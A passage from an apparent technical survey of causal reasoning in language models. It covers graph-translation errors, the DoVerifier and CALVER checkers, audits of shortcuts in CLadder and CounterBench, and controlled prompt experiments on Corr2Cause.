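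If the clinic had never recorded risk, its files would show only that 52% of the patients who took the drug went into hospital, against 38% of the others. These figures fit the clinic in the table, where the drug prevents admissions, but they also fit a clinic where risk has no influence on who takes the drug and the drug raises admissions by 14 points. A solver should then report that the effect cannot be determined from these data. Do-calculus is complete for this task: if a formula for the effect exists, the three rules and ordinary probability can derive it. A full search that finds no formula therefore proves that none exists, whereas a prompted model that finds none may have missed one. A solver that tries only back-door adjustment lacks this guarantee, because some effects require other formulas.

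### A correct calculation on the wrong graph

Suppose the language model leaves out the arrow from Z to X when it translates the clinic's report. In the resulting graph, risk affects admission but not who takes the drug, so there is no confounding. A solver that looks for the simplest valid formula will compare the two groups directly. Four in five drug-takers are at high risk, so their admission rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. One in five of the others is at high risk, so their rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The solver returns +0.14 and answers yes. This answer is correct for the graph the solver received, but it would lead a doctor to withdraw a drug that keeps people out of hospital.

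A correct graph with the wrong query can produce the same wrong number. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) includes a prompt that makes the model choose among ten types of query, such as a conditional probability, an average treatment effect or a counterfactual. If the model picks a conditional probability for the clinic's question, the solver doesn't adjust for risk and returns +0.14 again.

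A program that checks the graph against the data could catch the missing arrow in two ways. First, the faulty graph implies that risk and drug use are independent, but 80% of high-risk patients take the drug and only 20% of low-risk patients do. Second, *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) proves that all valid adjustment sets give the same effect if the graph is correct. Under the faulty graph, adjusting for nothing and adjusting for risk both count as valid, yet they give +0.14 and −0.10. Neither test would catch a reversed arrow, which fits the data equally well, as in the hospital example. A causal discovery program working from independence facts could not rule it out either.

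The number of wrong arrows in a model's graph is a poor guide to whether the solver's answer will be wrong. Vaidya and colleagues prove this with a graph like the clinic's plus any number of irrelevant arrows. If there are 47 irrelevant arrows and the model misses only one of the confounder's arrows, its graph scores 0.99 on edge-F1, the F1 score for arrows, but the solver will still accept an invalid formula. A model can also reverse every irrelevant arrow and score close to zero without changing the answer.

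### How often the translation has to be right

For yes/no questions, a simple sum shows what a hybrid needs. Let p be the share of questions that the model translates faithfully, and suppose that the solver is perfect and that a faulty translation leads to a coin flip. Then

accuracy = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5p

The hybrid needs p above 0.9 to beat a prompted model that scores 95%, and above 0.8 to beat one that scores 90%. Current reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on CLadder, perhaps with the help of shortcuts in the wording.

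This assumes that the solver has the right probabilities, that the model reports the solver's answer unchanged, and that both systems face the same questions. The coin flip is the least realistic assumption. In the clinic, the missing arrow produces the wrong answer every time. An error in an irrelevant part of the graph does no harm at all. If g is the accuracy after a faulty translation, the sum becomes p + (1 − p)g, and the requirement changes a lot:

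| Accuracy after a faulty translation (g) | p needed to beat 95% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% |

Questions that ask for a number are closer to the first row, since a wrong formula will rarely produce the right number by luck.

The sum also treats all translation failures alike, although some are easy to detect. If the model writes a graph that the solver cannot read, the system can fall back on the prompted answer, which takes extra time but does not reduce accuracy. The hybrid is then more accurate overall if the solver beats the prompted model on the questions with readable graphs. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) reports a run on Corr2Cause in which Qwen3.5-27B wrote a valid CPDAG for 81.3% of the problems, and 98.4% of those graphs implied the right answer. Guessing on the rest would give about 89% accuracy overall,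 and falling back on a good prompted model could do considerably better.

### Measured translation errors

Vaidya and colleagues measured both the translation and the final answers of such a system. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, read short texts based on 80 causal graphs and had to find a set of variables to adjust for. It made eight attempts at each text, each with its own graph. The system merged the eight graphs into one consensus graph and passed it to an exact solver. Alternatively, a checker called CALVER tested each attempt against the graph from that attempt and picked the best one. Three repetitions gave 240 cases for each style of text.

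| How the text describes the causes | Exact graphs (all 240 cases) | Solver correct (153 cases) | Checker correct (153 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names each arrow in words | 39% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Explains mechanisms | 34% | 96.7% | 82.4% |
| Tells a story with distracting details | 6% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The last two columns cover only cases with at least one readable graph, so they leave out more than a third of the total and overstate the performance of both methods. Even so, the solver did far better than one would expect from the first column. On the 153 cases with stories, 17.2% of the graphs were exact. If that figure describes the consensus graphs, about 80% of the inexact ones must still have led to a valid answer. Many of the errors were therefore in parts of the graph that did not matter for the question, which makes exact recovery too strict a measure of p.

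Translation also gets harder as the wording becomes less direct. In another test, the team described parts of published causal networks in the same three styles. One part has the same graph as the clinic example, but with three proteins: PKC influences both PKA and Raf, and PKA influences Raf. The first version states that PKC "has a direct effect on PKA and Raf", while the third describes how PKC activity drives the other two and how PKA then shapes Raf. Across the networks, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 83% of graphs exactly from the first style, 37% from the second and 34% from the third. Mistral NeMo 12B recovered 67% from the second and 64% from the third. These figures are probably optimistic, since the team kept only texts from which a program could recover the original graph. With a looser filter, Qwen's exact recovery on the second and third styles fell to about 21%.

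Asking the model several times does not reliably expose the errors. Vaidya and colleagues had hoped to use agreement among the eight graphs to decide when to trust the solver, but the median pairwise agreement was still 0.92 on the stories, where few graphs were exact. The model tended to misread a story the same way each time. A rule that trusted the solver whenever agreement exceeded 0.5 would have sent every case to the solver.

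These texts were at least short and self-contained. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) used 174 questions from published research and textbooks, with the real datasets. A model described as state of the art had to write a formal specification, including the type of research design, the treatment, the outcome and the variables to control for. It chose the right type of design in 81% of cases but got the whole specification right in only 38%. With p = 0.38, the simple sum gives an accuracy of 69%. The grading was strict, and some mismatches would hardly change an estimate. But a specification also failed if it controlled for an effect of the treatment, which can cause as large an error as the missing arrow in the clinic.

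*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone corrects the translation. Nine models read descriptions of real studies, committed to a design, and then wrote code to analyse matching artificial data. They recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases with their own designs and in 51.5% with the reference design. Some of this gain may come from the instructions that accompanied the reference design, such as which form of standard error to use. In the remaining 48.5% of cases, the models failed even though the design was right. They wrote the analysis code themselves, so these are the failures that a fixed solver might prevent.

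Counting arrows would miss smaller errors. *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (2025) used Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to turn sentences about causes into logical forms. The model sometimes left out the sign, which shows whether a quantity rises or falls, or merged two quantities into one. For a sentence where the cause was the age of the Earth, it returned "convection", which is a process, not a quantity. Phi-4 was still generally better at picking out the relevant quantities than the symbolic parser or a combination of the two.

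A solver also needs numbers, which a correct graph does not supply. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, gave four models the graphs of seven real systems and asked them to estimate the size of each effect without any data. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 gave varying estimates over 25 runs, even at the setting that should make their output most repeatable. False arrows in one graph worsened the estimates of every model except GPT-5.4, whose estimates improved on the main measure of error. If a hybrid gets its probabilities this way, the solver's proof covers only its calculations, not the model's guesses that go into them.

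### What DoVerifier proves

DoVerifier, which He and colleagues designed mainly for grading, checks whether two causal expressions are equal under a given graph. It does not compute effects. Suppose the reference answer for the clinic is P(Y | X, Z) and a model writes P(Y | do(X), Z). A program that compares the text will mark this as wrong, but the two expressions are equal by rule 2 because holding risk fixed removes the confounding.

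The program uses breadth-first search to find a chain of rules that connects the model's expression to the reference expression. It starts from the model's expression and applies every rule of do-calculus or probability whose conditions hold in the graph. Each new expression joins a queue, and the program processes the queue in order, so it examines every expression one step away before those two steps away, and so on. The search ends when the program reaches the reference expression, runs out of new expressions or hits a limit on the number of steps.

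He and colleagues prove that the search is sound, meaning that any chain it finds is a valid derivation under the graph, and complete, meaning that it will find a chain if one exists. Completeness holds without a step limit because a finite set of variables allows only finitely many expressions, and the program never examines the same one twice. With a limit, the program finds every chain up to that length, but a failure to find one is inconclusive unless the program has run out of expressions. The limit was five steps in a test on artificial pairs and 20 on CLadder. Limits matter because the work can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible moves at each step, five steps could mean 100,000 chains. CLadder's graphs are so small that each search took only milliseconds.

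The proofs cover a language in which every expression is a single term, such as P(Y | do(X), Z). This language excludes sums and products, so DoVerifier cannot represent the whole back-door formula. He and colleagues also argue, from the known completeness of do-calculus, that the rules can derive every equality that is true under the graph. But that completeness result allows derivations to pass through sums and products, so it does not automatically apply to a search limited to single terms.

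In the artificial test, DoVerifier achieved 100% precision and recall on more than 10,000 pairs of expressions. The team made each pair by applying one to four valid rules, so the two expressions were always equal. This tests well whether the program finds derivations, but not whether it rejects false ones, because precision cannot fall below 100% when every pair is a true match.

### Results on CLadder

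The team then asked four small models from 2023 and 2024 to write formulas for CLadder questions. The table shows the share of formulas that each method accepted, and the share that DoVerifier accepted after the models received feedback.

| Model | Exact text match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
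| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Llama-3.1-8B's score rises from 0.57 to 0.73 only because the same formulas were graded by a different method. The scores measure whether the formulas are correct, not how often the models reached the right yes-or-no answer. The GPT-4o column is good evidence for using a formal checker. For the last two models, GPT-4o accepted fewer formulas than exact match did, so it must have rejected many that were identical to the reference.

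Some of the formulas that only DoVerifier accepted may still be wrong, because the models' responses supplied the graph as well as the formula. Most of the equalities it found replaced an intervention with an observation, as in the step from P(Y | do(X), Z) to P(Y | X, Z). That step is valid only if no open path from a confounder remains. If the model's graph omits a confounder's arrow, the step will look valid and the checker will accept the formula. He et al. state that a verified formula has no practical validity unless the graph is accurate.

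CLadder also makes the translation unusually easy. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), the benchmark uses templates to turn each graph and query into text, so the model only has to reverse a regular process. Each item also comes with a list that matches events to symbols. He and colleagues used this list directly and observed no parsing errors on well-formed items, but a hospital report would not come with one.

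### The feedback hints

The last column of the table depends on a part of the system that has no proof. A separate routine inspects the model's formula and graph together, adds a hint to the original prompt, and has the model answer again. One hint warns against conditioning on a mediator, which is correct for estimating a total effect but wrong for a direct effect. Another hint, used when none of the observed variables matter, recommends P(Y) with no conditions. Taken literally, this also removes do(X), even if X has an effect.

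The strangest hint concerns confounders. If the model conditions on a variable that causes the outcome, the hint is to set that variable by intervention instead. For the clinic, this would change P(Y | do(X), Z) to P(Y | do(X), do(Z)), the distribution of outcomes if someone also controlled the patients' risk. The two expressions are equal under the clinic's graph, so the change achieves nothing. The missing step is to average over the risk groups. He and colleagues mention front-door adjustment as a reason for the hint, but that method uses a mediator and does not require intervening on the confounder.

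The scores still rose after feedback, by 20 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by three for Gemma. He and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that a second attempt might have helped regardless of the hint. They did not run a control that only asked the models to check their work. The routine that writes the hints also does not receive the original question, so a revised formula can be valid under the graph and still answer a different question. The routine also cannot repair a faulty graph. He and colleagues add that some frontier models already score close to the maximum on CLadder, which leaves the value of the hints for current models untested.

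### Checking without a reference answer

Vaidya and colleagues adapted DoVerifier for systems in use, which have no reference answer to compare a formula with. A language model made eight attempts at each of 240 questions, DoVerifier tried to prove the formula from each attempt, and the system chose the first attempt with a proof. This raised accuracy from 49.6% for the first attempt to 80.0%. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 93.5% on questions with confounding, and from 31.6% to 64.6% on questions with a tempting but wrong mediator. Before the test, the team confirmed that DoVerifier could derive the right formula for every question and could not derive a paired wrong one. This fills part of the gap in the original artificial test.

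Their own checker, CALVER, has a guarantee for questions about whether an effect exceeds a threshold. The model sets out each attempt in six parts, from the graph to the final answer, and CALVER checks them one by one. For a question like the clinic's, the program tests whether the adjustment set is valid, recalculates the effect and compares the result with the model's number and answer. If the graph and probabilities are correct, these checks guarantee the final answer as long as the adjustment set excludes the treatment, the outcome and all effects of the treatment, and the true effect is not too close to the threshold.

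An audit showed that both conditions are necessary. Of 2,376 attempts by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 585 passed all six checks, but 51 of these gave the wrong answer. In 45 of the 51, the effect was within 0.02 of zero, the margin of error that the program allowed. A model can report −0.005 for a true effect of +0.01 and pass the numerical check despite getting the direction wrong. In the other six, the model had included the treatment in its own adjustment set. No wrong answer met both extra conditions. However, fewer than half of the correct attempts passed all six checks, even before the extra conditions were applied.

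The guarantee applies only when someone supplies the correct graph. If the model builds the graph itself, CALVER can check only that an answer is consistent with the model's reading of the text, so it accepts wrong answers that are consistent with a misreading. The checker also needs at least one valid attempt to choose from. It helped most on questions with several correct answers, such as finding any valid adjustment set, because a majority vote can split between the correct answers and let a single common error win. On CLadder and Corr2Cause, where each question has only one correct answer, CALVER stayed within two points of a simple majority vote in every configuration.

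## Tests of whether benchmark scores measure causal reasoning

Many tests of solvers and checkers use CLadder, but prompted models now do so well on it that a solver looks unnecessary. GPT-5.5 with a medium reasoning setting answers 94.7% of CLadder questions correctly without any causal module. If a hybrid with a perfect solver were right half the time on questions it mistranslated, it would have to translate about 89% of the questions faithfully to match that score.

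This comparison matters only if the score measures causal reasoning. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that the leading models most likely exploit superficial patterns in its questions. They show convincingly that such patterns exist and are enough for a high score, but their evidence that the leading models depend on them is weaker.

### How CLadder makes its questions

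The generator fills its templates with a causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten types of question. These include questions about the overall probability of an event, the average effect of a treatment and the part of an effect that runs through a mediator. A setting called polarity determines whether the question is about, for example, an increase or a decrease. Switching it reverses the right answer.

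Because the generator can produce new questions, memorising the published ones should not help much. Clarke and colleagues made 9,866 new questions for their audit. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% on these, GPT-4 scored 71.0%, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% without reasoning.

### Shortcuts built into the questions

Many of the questions about average treatment effects give the probability of the outcome without the treatment and then with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase or decrease the chance of the outcome. Almost all of them can be answered by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Some questions list as many as seven probabilities, but the first two are enough. A similar method works for questions about the effect of a treatment on the people who received it.

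If the graph contains no confounding, comparing two numbers is the correct method, so a model that checks the graph first and a model that never reads it will give the same answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) similarly argues that, in training, a reward for the final answer cannot distinguish associational from interventional reasoning when both produce the same output. The two kinds of reasoning would produce different answers in the hospital example, because its raw and adjusted rates support opposite conclusions.

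Other answers don't depend on the numbers. For questions about collider bias, the generator prints a correlation but never uses it. The answer is always no if the question asks whether one variable affects the other, and always yes if it asks whether there is no effect.

To measure how well such patterns alone predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained it on surface features, such as question length, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether the text contains words like "increase" or "not". The classifier reached 87% on held-out questions, higher than GPT-5.5 without reasoning and far above CARE-CA's 63%.

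Language models can learn the patterns too. Four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions. The team then trained them further on published CLadder data. After 2,000 examples all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%. The smallest model improved about as fast as the largest, which suggests that the models were learning something simple.

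Newer commercial models may have had similar training by accident. CLadder's public release includes over 41,000 sample questions, which other people have copied into many public repositories. Newer models have scored steadily higher, which could be because they saw this data or because they reason better. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to find out.

### Questions with missing information

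Clarke and colleagues also removed information that a causal calculation needs. Deleting the background statement, the description of the graph or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without the graph, the question doesn't show which variables to adjust for, so a model that relied on the graph should have done much worse.

However, these questions are about everyday things, so a model could guess many of the missing arrows from general knowledge. It could also assume no confounding, which gives the right answer to many items. CLadder can replace the everyday words with nonsense ones, and repeating the experiment that way would rule out guessing from general knowledge.

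Deleting probabilities lowered scores more. The team removed the first, the second or all of them, which should have reduced the models to guessing, but they still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. General knowledge could again explain part of this, because in CLadder's easy version the causes in each everyday story have effects in a consistent direction. About a tenth of the questions are also deterministic counterfactuals, which rely on stated rules rather than probabilities. If the audit included these questions, they would have lost no information needed to answer them and could account for up to five of the points.

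A model that gets points by guessing from the story is not doing a causal calculation, so this result counts against CLadder as a measure of causal reasoning. But it doesn't show that the models ignore the numbers when they have them. CLadder's hard version reverses the direction of the effects in its stories, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy version and 94.5% on the hard one. A model that relied on a fixed link between story and answer would have done well on one version and badly on the other.

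One experiment deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from each question. GPT-5.2 answered each full question 100 times, and each version with a token missing 100 times. In one case, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy from 100% to about 0%. A nearly identical question with different variable names started at 8% and rose to almost 100% after certain deletions. A sound method would not produce such large differences in accuracy from such small changes in wording.

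But these results are apparently for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The questions were also only about the overall probability of an event, which takes arithmetic but no causal inference. GPT-5.2 scores 74.9% on this type of question without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so the reasoning version has much less room for such swings.

### The CounterBench result

If the models had learned to reason about causes, they should also do well on a similar test from a different team. Clarke and colleagues checked this with CounterBench, where guessing gives 50%. All the commercial models scored between 48.6% (GPT-3.5) and 52.2% (GPT-4o). GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%, and the random forest scored 79.1%. The audit concludes that high performance on CLadder does not generalise.

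Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, print a typical CounterBench question. Blorn causes Fizo, Fizo or Blorn causes Plim, and Plim starts a chain of events that ends in Jext. Someone observed Plim. Would Jext occur without Fizo? The standard method has three steps:

1. Use the observation to infer what happened. Plim occurred, so Fizo or Blorn must have occurred. Fizo comes from Blorn, so Blorn occurred in either case.
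2. Set Fizo to false and leave Blorn as it was.
3. Apply the rules again from the start. Blorn still causes Plim, and the chain continues to Jext, so the answer is yes.

Chen and colleagues designed a prompt called CoIn that turns reasoning about these questions into a search. The model makes one inference at a time, evaluates how promising each step is, and returns to an earlier point if another route looks better. CoIn reached 93% accuracy, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it improved on other prompts by nearly 20%.

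The prompt's format explains at least some of the audit's low scores. Clarke and colleagues asked the commercial models for a one-word answer. GPT-4o scored 52.2%, close to what Chen and colleagues measured before CausalCoT raised its score by 23 points. When Avsian and colleagues asked models to show their reasoning step by step on 1,000 CounterBench questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 76.0% and Qwen2.5 72B scored 82.8%. Qwen2.5 is older than CounterBench, so it cannot have been trained on these questions. Model size also matters, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the only model in both studies, scored 50.5% in each.

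The one-word format is a poor explanation for the results of models with reasoning switched on, because they can work through the steps before they answer. The audit's results for these models also conflict with another paper. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.5, and reports that all of them scored substantially higher on CounterBench than on the paper's own benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 on the paper's benchmark, so its CounterBench score must have been far above the audit's 50.3%.

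A mismatch in conventions could produce scores near chance. In the example, the answer is yes only if Blorn is the only possible cause of Fizo, and the question doesn't rule out others. If Fizo can have another cause, Blorn may never have occurred, and preventing Fizo would have prevented Jext. A model that allows for other causes but has to answer in one word might answer no every time. According to the file names, the data is balanced, presumably between yes and no, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. Counting each model's yes and no answers would show whether this happened.

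A simple mix-up in the answer key is less likely, because the random forest could not have reached 79.1% with a scrambled key. Still, the models' scores are suspiciously similar. All 13 scores for models without extra CLadder training are within the range expected from guessing on 1,200 questions. It would be strange for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning to be equally bad at following a chain of made-up events, so the cause is probably in the set-up.

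The random forest's score on CounterBench is also puzzling, because the questions closely resemble CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals. On those, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing. Perhaps it learned a cue from the other CLadder questions that happens to work on CounterBench. If so, CounterBench also contains shortcuts, and its scores do not reliably measure causal reasoning either.

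### How much the audit proves

A shortcut is enough for a high score, but a high-scoring model may not have used it. Some of the audit's results suggest that the best models do not always use the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the new CLadder questions.

| Model | All questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
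| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 91.7 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 94.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning | 93.5 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

Surface features did not help the random forest answer deterministic counterfactual questions, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning answered 94% of them correctly. The collider questions have the easiest shortcut in the benchmark, yet GPT-5.2 with reasoning answered only 58.6% of them correctly. A model that had learned the generator's patterns from its training data should have learned this shortcut early.

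Results from the models that the team trained on CLadder also fit poorly with the audit's explanation. After training on 4,000 examples, these models scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, up from about 50%. If exposure to CLadder explained the frontier models' high scores, one would expect them to show some of the same benefit on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier models do not seem to rely on the features that transferred.

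These results don't prove that the frontier models reason causally, because a large model could have learned patterns too subtle for the random forest to detect, and deterministic counterfactuals require little more than careful logic. The audit does show that a CLadder score is not enough to determine whether a model reasons causally.

This problem weakens the evidence both for and against adding modules. A prompted model's 94.7% does not show that a solver is unnecessary, because the model may do much worse when the raw comparison gives the wrong answer. Nor does a hybrid's gain of a few points on CLadder show that it reasons better about causes, since its extra text may simply help the model find the right two numbers. Even a solver-based hybrid can leave out a confounder when translating a question and still be marked correct if the raw comparison gives the right answer. DoVerifier avoids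 part of this problem by grading formulas instead of yes/no answers, but the formulas come from the same template-based questions.

### What a fair test would need

The most useful change would be to pair questions that have the same numbers but different graphs, and to award a point only when both answers are correct. In the hospital example, reversing the arrow between age and drug changes the answer from plus 10 points to minus 14. A model that ignores the graph would give the same answer to both questions, so it would get at most one right and score no points for the pair.

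The test should also allow the answer "cannot be determined". Removing a necessary probability from a question would then change the correct answer to that option, and a model could not score by guessing from the story. Solvers that can detect unidentifiable queries would suit this test, but a prompted model could score just as well.

*RE-IMAGINE* describes a pipeline that creates new variations of benchmark questions automatically. It turns a question into symbolic form, changes that form, recalculates the answer and adds the change to the question's text. When the change was a counterfactual assumption, accuracy on CLadder fell by about 20%, even for the best model in each of the three families tested in 2025. The extra reasoning step is probably not the main reason for the drop, because in the paper's experiments with school mathematics, models did worse on altered questions with three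 steps than on original ones with seven. But the new CLadder questions still start from the old templates, so they may keep some of the shortcuts.

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping a generator and its data private. Where that is impractical, they recommend comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the public data. On the current CLadder, this would raise the baseline from 50% to 87%. The CounterBench dispute is a reason to state all conventions within the question itself and to try more than one prompt format.

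Grading a model's reasoning as well as its answer would help, but it is difficult. Wang and colleagues use GPT-5.4 to turn a model's free-form explanation into a graph and judge each causal link. Their process score measures whether the explanation itself supports the link, not whether the link is true. On their benchmark, CausalCoT and CoIn improved GPT-5.5's overall score by only 2.6 and 1.4 points. The two methods' large gains on CounterBench may therefore depend on its short, rule-based questions.

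A model's explanation can also be inconsistent with its answer. In Avsian and colleagues' example, a model argued that Jext would still occur and then answered no. A hybrid with a solver is easier to inspect because researchers can save the language model's graph and query and grade them separately from the final answer.

Finally, the hybrid and prompted approaches need to use the same language model with the same reasoning setting. Switching on reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT models in the table by 9 to 15 points, several times CARE-CA's three-point gain on CLadder.

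## Controlled experiments on prompts, explicit graphs and tool calls

Even when a hybrid and a prompted model use the same language model and reasoning setting, they differ in more than the external module. The hybrid's prompt usually contains more detailed instructions, and its model often gets an extra turn and may have to write out a causal graph before any external program runs. Any of these differences could raise the score by itself. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 try to separate their effects by adding or removing one component at a time, mostly on Corr2Cause.

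### One Corr2Cause item, step by step

Corr2Cause questions are about variables with no meaning, so remembered facts don't help. One of the test items has five variables, A to E. It lists correlations and independence facts, and asks whether A and C have at least one common effect. The independence facts concern four pairs:

| Pair | Independent if one holds fixed |
|---|---|
| A and B | nothing |
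| B and D | A and C |
| C and E | A and B |
| D and E | A and C |

The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, solves the item in four steps:

1. Find the skeleton, which consists of the links without their directions. Start with all ten pairs linked, and delete the link between any two variables that are independent under some condition. This leaves A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D.
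2. Find the colliders. A and B have no link but share the neighbours C and E. If C were a mediator or a confounder between A and B, they would correlate when nothing is held fixed. They don't, so C must be a collider, and so must E. This gives A → C ← B and A → E ← B.
3. Add the arrows that these colliders force, using what are known as Meek's rules. If D caused C, then C would be a collider between B and D, but B and D become independent only when C is among the variables held fixed. So the arrow must be C → D. If D caused A, the graph would contain the loop A → C → D → A. So the arrow must be A → D.
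4. Check the claim. Both A and C cause D, so the answer is yes.

In this item the facts settle all six arrows, so there is only one graph to check. Other items leave some arrows open.

Qwen3.5-27B got this item wrong when it had instructions for the PC algorithm but did not have to write down a graph. In 47,000 characters of reasoning, it treated A as the collider on the path B → E ← A → D, although the collider is E. It concluded that A and D could not be linked, and so missed the only common effect.

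Jin and colleagues included six types of claim, such as direct cause, indirect cause and common effect. The right answer is yes for only 180 of the 1,162 test items, so a model that always answers no is about 85% accurate. Researchers therefore mainly report the F1 score for the yes answers. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 29.1, compared with 20.4 for random guessing.

### Instructions, turns and written graphs

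Early attempts to improve on this split the PC algorithm into separate prompts. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, asked one sub-question per step and added each answer to the next prompt. With five language models, this beat the other prompts they tried. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, used four prompts. After each one, a small program extracted the list of links or colliders and inserted it into the next prompt. F1 rose from 66.3 to 83.8 for o3-mini and from 64.6 to 79.8 for DeepSeek-R1. In these systems, however, the models had more turns, wrote much more text and passed on a partial graph, and any of these changes could explain the gain.

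*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (September 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate the effects of prompts, explicit graphs and tool calls. It introduces a method called Structured Thinking. In the first turn, the model follows the PC algorithm and writes its own CPDAG by filling in a form with the variables, the skeleton, the unlinked pairs, the colliders, and the directed and undirected links. In the second turn, it receives the completed form with the original question and checks the claim against the graph. The method uses no solver or further training, so it is still the prompted approach.

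The baseline is a single turn with instructions for the PC algorithm. Over three runs with different random seeds, Structured Thinking raised the average F1 of Qwen3.5-27B from 77.5 to 86.5. The individual gains were 12.8, 4.0 and 10.2 points, and the smallest was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from recognising true claims that the baseline had missed, which raised recall from 72% to 86%.

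The controls and ablations are single runs with the same model:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Structured Thinking | 86.4 |
| without strict enforcement of the form | 76.9 |
| without free reasoning before the form | 72.0 |
| without instructions for the PC algorithm | 36.2 |
| One turn with instructions (baseline) | 73.0 |
| Two turns, with the analysis written as prose | 67.6 |

The instructions matter most. Without them, the model still had a form for its graph but scored far below the baseline. But instructions alone were not enough to match Structured Thinking, since the baseline had them too. An extra turn was not enough either, because the version with two turns of prose scored almost 19 points below Structured Thinking. That version also scored 5.4 points below the baseline, but the baseline varied by more than six points between seeds, so the difference does not show that writing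 prose does harm.

The comparison with prose has a flaw, which the paper partly acknowledges. The baseline's instructions incorrectly call for a collider wherever two unlinked variables share a neighbour, omitting the condition about what must be held fixed to make the two variables independent. In the five-variable item, a model that followed them literally would wrongly draw B → C ← D. The prose version used the same instructions, whereas Structured Thinking had the complete rule. The prose version also answered yes wrongly 71 times, against 27 for the baseline and 20 for Structured Thinking, and extra colliders could well lead to extra yes answers.

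A run with Qwen3.6-27B suggests that the better rule does not explain the whole improvement. When the model received the Structured Thinking instructions in a single turn and did not have to write a graph, it scored 74.5, slightly below its baseline of 75.9. With the graph, it scored 85.7. No one has yet tested two turns of prose with the complete rule, so the evidence supports writing the graph down, but the size of its advantage over well-instructed prose is uncertain.

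Enforcing the form helped mainly because it made the model finish the graph. A program with no causal knowledge restricted the model's output to text that fits the form, which raised the share of items with a usable graph from 74.5% to 97.2%. About 80% of the usable graphs were valid CPDAGs with or without this restriction.

### Stronger models, larger graphs and other puzzles

Models that already did well gained less. GPT-5.4-mini rose by 3.2 points, from 85.4 to 88.6, and Gemma 4 31B by 2.0, from 85.4 to 87.4. GPT-5.4-mini's gain was ten more correct answers out of 1,162 in a single run, which could be chance. It also scored higher with one prompt than o3-mini did with all four of Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's prompts, although the instructions were worded differently. Newer models may therefore do unaided much of what a written graph helped models do in 2025.

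The advantage grows with the size of the problem, at least for Qwen3.5-27B. Averaged over the three seeds, it was 5.2 points with five variables and 11.9 with six. In a pilot with 300 questions about random seven-variable graphs, the baseline scored 28.4, recognising only 18% of the true claims, and Structured Thinking scored 91.9. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 27.3 to 37.3 on the same questions, probably because it made too many mistakes when building the graph. A stronger model might show a similar advantage on graphs large enough to be difficult for it, but the team did not test this.

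Two experiments tested versions of GPT-5.6 called Terra and Luna on other kinds of puzzle. StepGame puzzles describe the relative positions of objects, and CLUTRR puzzles describe family relationships. The model first turned the story into prose notes or a graph, then answered using only the notes or graph. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Puzzle and model | Answers from the story | From prose notes | From its own graph | From a correct graph |
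|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGame, Terra | 99.7 | 70.6 | 83.1 | 94.2 |
| StepGame, Luna | 99.4 | 19.4 | 71.4 | 98.1 |
| CLUTRR, Terra | 69.1 | 70.6 | 17.8 | 34.1 |
| CLUTRR, Luna | 68.4 | 55.0 | 22.2 | 34.1 |

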